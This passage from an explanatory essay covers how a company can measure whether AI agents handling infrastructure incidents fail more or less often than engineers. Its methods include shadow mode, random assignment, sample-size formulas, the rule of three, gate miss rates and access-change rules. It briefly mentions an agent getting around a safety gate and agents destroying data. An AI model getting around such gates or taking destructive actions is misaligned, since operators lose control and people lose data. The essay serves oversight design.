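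The company should also set its severity scale before it sees results. A simple scale could have four bands for outages: no effect on customers, less than one service-hour, one to 20 service-hours, and more than 20. Permanent data loss needs its own band. Whoever assigns incidents to bands shouldn't know whether an agent or an engineer did the work.

Most companies would probably go wrong in their logging, because engineers leave less complete records than agents do. If each group causes 100 small faults, and all of the agents' faults are recorded but only 40 of the engineers', agents will appear to cause two and a half times as many. Companies can fix this by sending everyone's commands through the same gateway, which records the operator, command, target and result. An automatic monitor should also open an incident whenever a service gets worse, whoever was working on it.

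With this logging in place, the company can record the human failure rate before it introduces agents. Three months at 1,000 changes a month might produce 60 failed changes, or 2%. The true rate could plausibly lie between about 1.5% and 2.6%, so a shorter record would be of little use. Companies that already have agents can no longer record this baseline. They can still run a randomised comparison, but it won't measure any effect that agents have had on how engineers work.

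### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, an agent receives the same alerts as the engineer on call and writes down what it would do, but a program blocks its commands from running. Malik's advisory level is similar, except that engineers see the agent's suggestions. Hiding the suggestions until the engineer has finished gives a better measurement, because an engineer who sees them may copy the agent, and their agreement will look like evidence that the agent was right.

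Experienced reviewers can then compare the agent's proposal with the engineer's commands, without knowing which is which. They should mark each as correct, harmless but useless, or harmful, because the agent's proposal can differ from the engineer's commands without being wrong.

Shadow mode is especially good at finding unnecessary repairs, which most controlled tests leave out. If an alert clears by itself after four minutes and the agent would have restarted the database after two, the log shows that the restart would have been unnecessary.

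Shadow mode works less well for long repairs. An agent normally chooses its second command after seeing the result of its first, and in shadow mode there is no result. The reviewers can judge the first command, but not whether the agent would have noticed and corrected a mistake. The agent also needs a copy of any files that reading could damage, as in the SQLite recovery.

A few weeks in shadow mode can be enough to rule out a bad agent, but not to show that an agent is safe. If reviewers find no harmful proposals in 100 incidents, the true rate of harmful proposals could still be as high as 3%.

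### Random assignment

After shadow mode, the company can let the agent act on some incidents and send the others to engineers. A program should assign each incident at random as soon as its alert opens, before anyone has judged how hard it is. If people assign the incidents, they will give the agent the easy ones.

The random draw that assigns incidents to the agent or a human should include only incidents that the agent has permission to handle. There should be separate draws for each incident category and for day and night, so that neither side gets most of the 3 a.m. alerts by chance. Alerts from one outage should all go to the same operator, because two operators repairing the same database would interfere with each other, and nobody could tell whose repair had failed.

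Engineers should also use any new gate the company has built for the agent, so that the trial measures only the effect of the operator. Comparing the agents' results with the earlier human record gives the net operational risk.

Agents will hand some incidents back to engineers. The company should still count these under the agent, because the agent received them first. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis, and the invented example below shows why it matters. The company assigns 1,000 incidents to agents and 1,000 to engineers, and the agents hand back 200 difficult ones. Engineers fail on 20 of those, partly because the agent has used up time or changed something.

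| Way of counting | Agents' failures | Engineers' failures |
|---|---|---|
| By who finished the work | 16 of 800 (2.0%) | 44 of 1,200 (3.7%) |
| By first assignment | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |

The total is 60 failures whether we count by who started the task or by who finished it. The company had 50% more failures when an agent started the task than when a human did, but counting by who finished makes agents look much safer.

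The same rule should apply when an engineer steps in to stop an agent. Engineers must be free to do this, but the organisation should still count the incident as the agent's and record what the agent was about to do.

Reviewing agents' work may make engineers less careful with their own, and randomly assigning individual tasks doesn't solve this problem. A company could instead randomly assign whole teams or weeks, but it would need more data because incidents within one team or week resemble each other.

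### How many changes a trial needs

The gap in the example above, 36 failures against 24, could be due to chance. If agents and engineers were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine.

The usual formula for the number of changes needed on each side is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 2% and 1%, n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001, or about 2,300.

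| Failure rates | Changes needed per side | Duration at 1,000 changes a month in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 5 months |
| 3% and 2% | 3,800 | 8 months |
| 2% and 1.5% | 10,800 | 22 months |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 | About 147,000 | 25 years |

The last row uses the data-loss rates from the invented month. The formula is only approximate for such rare events, but clearly no company can run this trial. Even the shortest trial would take more than four months, so a company that replaces its model every four months would do so before the trial ended.

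Even if a long record showed for certain that engineers' changes fail 2% of the time, the company would still need about 1,300 changes by agents to detect a failure rate of 1%. Relying on that record would also lose the benefit of random assignment. Waymo explains that the precision of such a comparison depends mainly on the size of the smaller group.

A small trial can also miss a real difference between agents and engineers. Suppose both have a true failure rate of 2%. The company would need about 3,100 changes per side to show that agents are at most one percentage point worse, so finding "no significant difference" after 300 changes is almost no evidence that the failure rates are the same.

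These numbers apply only if each change is a separate test. If changes come in batches of ten and the correlation between results in a batch is 0.1, the company needs 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many changes.

### What a clean record proves

When an agent has never destroyed any data, the company can calculate an upper limit on its failure rate, though not a useful estimate of the rate itself. Medical researchers do the same for side effects that haven't appeared in a trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula.

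Suppose every action has the same probability p of destroying data. The chance that n independent actions all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, an agent needs to make 3 × 50,000 = 150,000 changes without a failure to show that its failure rate is below 1 in 50,000. At 1,500 changes a month, that takes more than eight years.

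A good agent can also easily fail this test, so failing it doesn't show that the agent is worse than people. An agent that destroys data once in 100,000 actions, half as often as the engineers in the example, has only a 22% chance of completing 150,000 actions without a loss. After a single loss, the company would need about 237,000 actions in total to show the same limit on the loss rate.

The derivation depends on two assumptions that often fail for agents. One is that each action is an independent test. If 15 alerts each reach 100 copies of an agent and all the copies respond alike, the 1,500 actions count as only 15 tests, and the upper limit is about 18% instead of 0.2%.

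The other assumption is that p stays the same, which fails if the model changes. If an agent makes 6,000 clean changes before it is replaced, its record supports an upper limit on p of 1 in 2,000. The next version starts with n = 0 unless the company has reason to think the two behave alike. In Sataua's article, MIT researcher Bryan Reimer made a similar objection to Waymo's figures, because the cars' software keeps changing. Waymo pools data across software releases, partly because splitting them would leave too few miles for firm conclusions. The pooled data are reasonable for estimating Waymo's past effect on safety, but weaker for forecasting the next release's.

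A clean record also needs to be complete. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from zero events. In an organisation, a mistaken deletion that nobody notices for six months counts as a clean action until someone finds it.

The company needs far fewer attempts if it counts only dangerous actions. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule of three to subgroups of patients, and the rule works for subgroups of changes too. In the invented month, 50 of the 1,500 changes cause all the data loss. A limit of 1 in 50,000 for all changes is therefore equivalent to 1 in 1,667 for those 50, and showing that the agent meets it takes 5,000 clean attempts. At 50 a month, that would still take more than eight years on a live system, but the company could run 5,000 attempts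 on copies of a database in days. The attempts would have to cover many different situations, because repeating one task 5,000 times mostly measures the risk of that task.

### When disasters are too rare to count

Companies can learn from events that are more common than disasters, but these are only substitutes. Scanlon and colleagues recommend caution in drawing conclusions about severe crashes from minor ones, because the causes may differ. Similarly, an agent could halve the number of bad timeouts and still be more likely than an engineer to delete a database.

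Near misses are the most direct substitute for counting disasters. If an agent names the wrong database in 40 deletion commands and by luck does no damage, the company learns far more from that than from a record of no disasters. But an engineer who notices the wrong server name before pressing Enter leaves no record, whereas an agent's blocked command does. A team that encourages people to report near misses will also seem to have more of them.

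A count of blocked actions is hard to interpret without the gate's miss rate. Suppose a gate blocks 30 harmful commands in a month. If it catches 89% of harmful commands, as Anthropic's classifier did in the company's experiment, about four got through. If it catches 13.6%, as the human testers did, about 191 got through. The organisation should regularly send known harmful commands through the gate on a test system. Without these tests, a drop in blocks could mean a safer agent, a weaker gate or an agent that has found a way around the gate.

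Rollback frequency can mislead in the same way as towing frequency after car crashes. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which only the other vehicle did. Operators also tow automated cars that can't resume driving on their own, so damage doesn't explain the gap. Similarly, an agent's changes may roll back at the first dip in performance, while engineers repair a fault without undoing the change. The agent would then have more rollbacks and perhaps less downtime. Rollback frequency also misses permanent deletions, because they can't be undone.

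Fault injection lets a company create the situations it fears, such as a nearly full disk with a replica about to reconnect, and give them to agents and engineers on a test system. The company should decide in advance which faults count. Tian and colleagues count every injected fault, even one whose symptoms vanish before the next measurement, so that quick repairs stay in the results. A company can also add a no-action run, as they did. The main weakness is that people can inject only the faults they have thought of. Engineers who know about the exercise are also likely to be more alert than on an ordinary night.

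Recovery drills measure the severity of incidents rather than their frequency. The company deletes a test database, restores it from the real backups, and records how long the restore takes and how much data is missing. A successful drill can still understate the severity of a real incident if the test database is much smaller than the live one, or if the agent's credentials would also let it delete the backups, as happened at PocketOS. During each drill, the company should also check what those credentials can access.

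### What to report and when to change access

The company needs every figure below for both agents and engineers, broken down by category of action. Malik's system promotes agents based on their success rate, speed, unnecessary or incorrect actions, rollbacks and human overrides. These measures are useful, but they describe only the agent, which can pass every threshold and still do worse than the people it replaces.

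| Quantity | How to report it |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Incidents and changes, by first assignment and model version |
| Failure rate | With its 95% confidence interval |
| Loss per incident | In service-hours, with the number of incidents in each severity band |
| Permanent data loss | Number of events, or the limit 3/n if there were none |
| Incidents handed back | Share, and the delay before an engineer took over |
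| Near misses | Number, with the gate's latest measured miss rate |
| Recovery | Time and missing data in the latest drill |
| Staff-hours | Repair, review and scoping |

An overall average isn't enough to decide on access, because an agent's good record on restarts could hide a bad one on databases. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* proposes requiring driverless cars to average a tenth of the human rates of crashes, injuries and deaths, and to do no worse than people in any single set of driving conditions. The first requirement seems too strict for an agent that restarts services, since a company benefits from any reduction in loss, but the second is worth copying.

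California applied this kind of separation to Waymo. On 11 November 2026, its vehicle regulator barred the company's driverless cars from freeways but let the city service continue. It acted after three cars had entered a closed construction zone and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars. According to Waymo, these incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The regulator couldn't have used the 82% figure to resolve its concern, because Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. Waymo had paused freeway rides after similar incidents in May and resumed them from late July, so its first corrections evidently hadn't been enough.

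A company should write its own rule before the trial starts, when nobody yet depends on the agent. One possible version, applied to each category separately, is:

- Widen access by one level if the trial shows that the agent's loss per incident is no higher than the engineers', within a margin set in advance, and the latest recovery drill succeeded.
- Go back to approval of each action if the agent fails six times in any block of 200 actions where engineers fail 1% of the time. An agent as good as the engineers has less than a 2% chance of this in one block, while one that fails 5% of the time has a 94% chance.
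- Withdraw write access at once after permanent data loss or an attempt to get around a gate, and check whether the same flaw could affect other categories. Restore access only after the agent has handled many variations of the incident correctly on a copy.
- After a change of model, instructions or tools, return to approval until the new version has passed the stored incidents and a period in shadow mode.
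- Leave irreversible actions to engineers until the agent has enough varied, clean attempts to show a rate no higher than theirs. If the company can't collect that many, the agent should only prepare the command.
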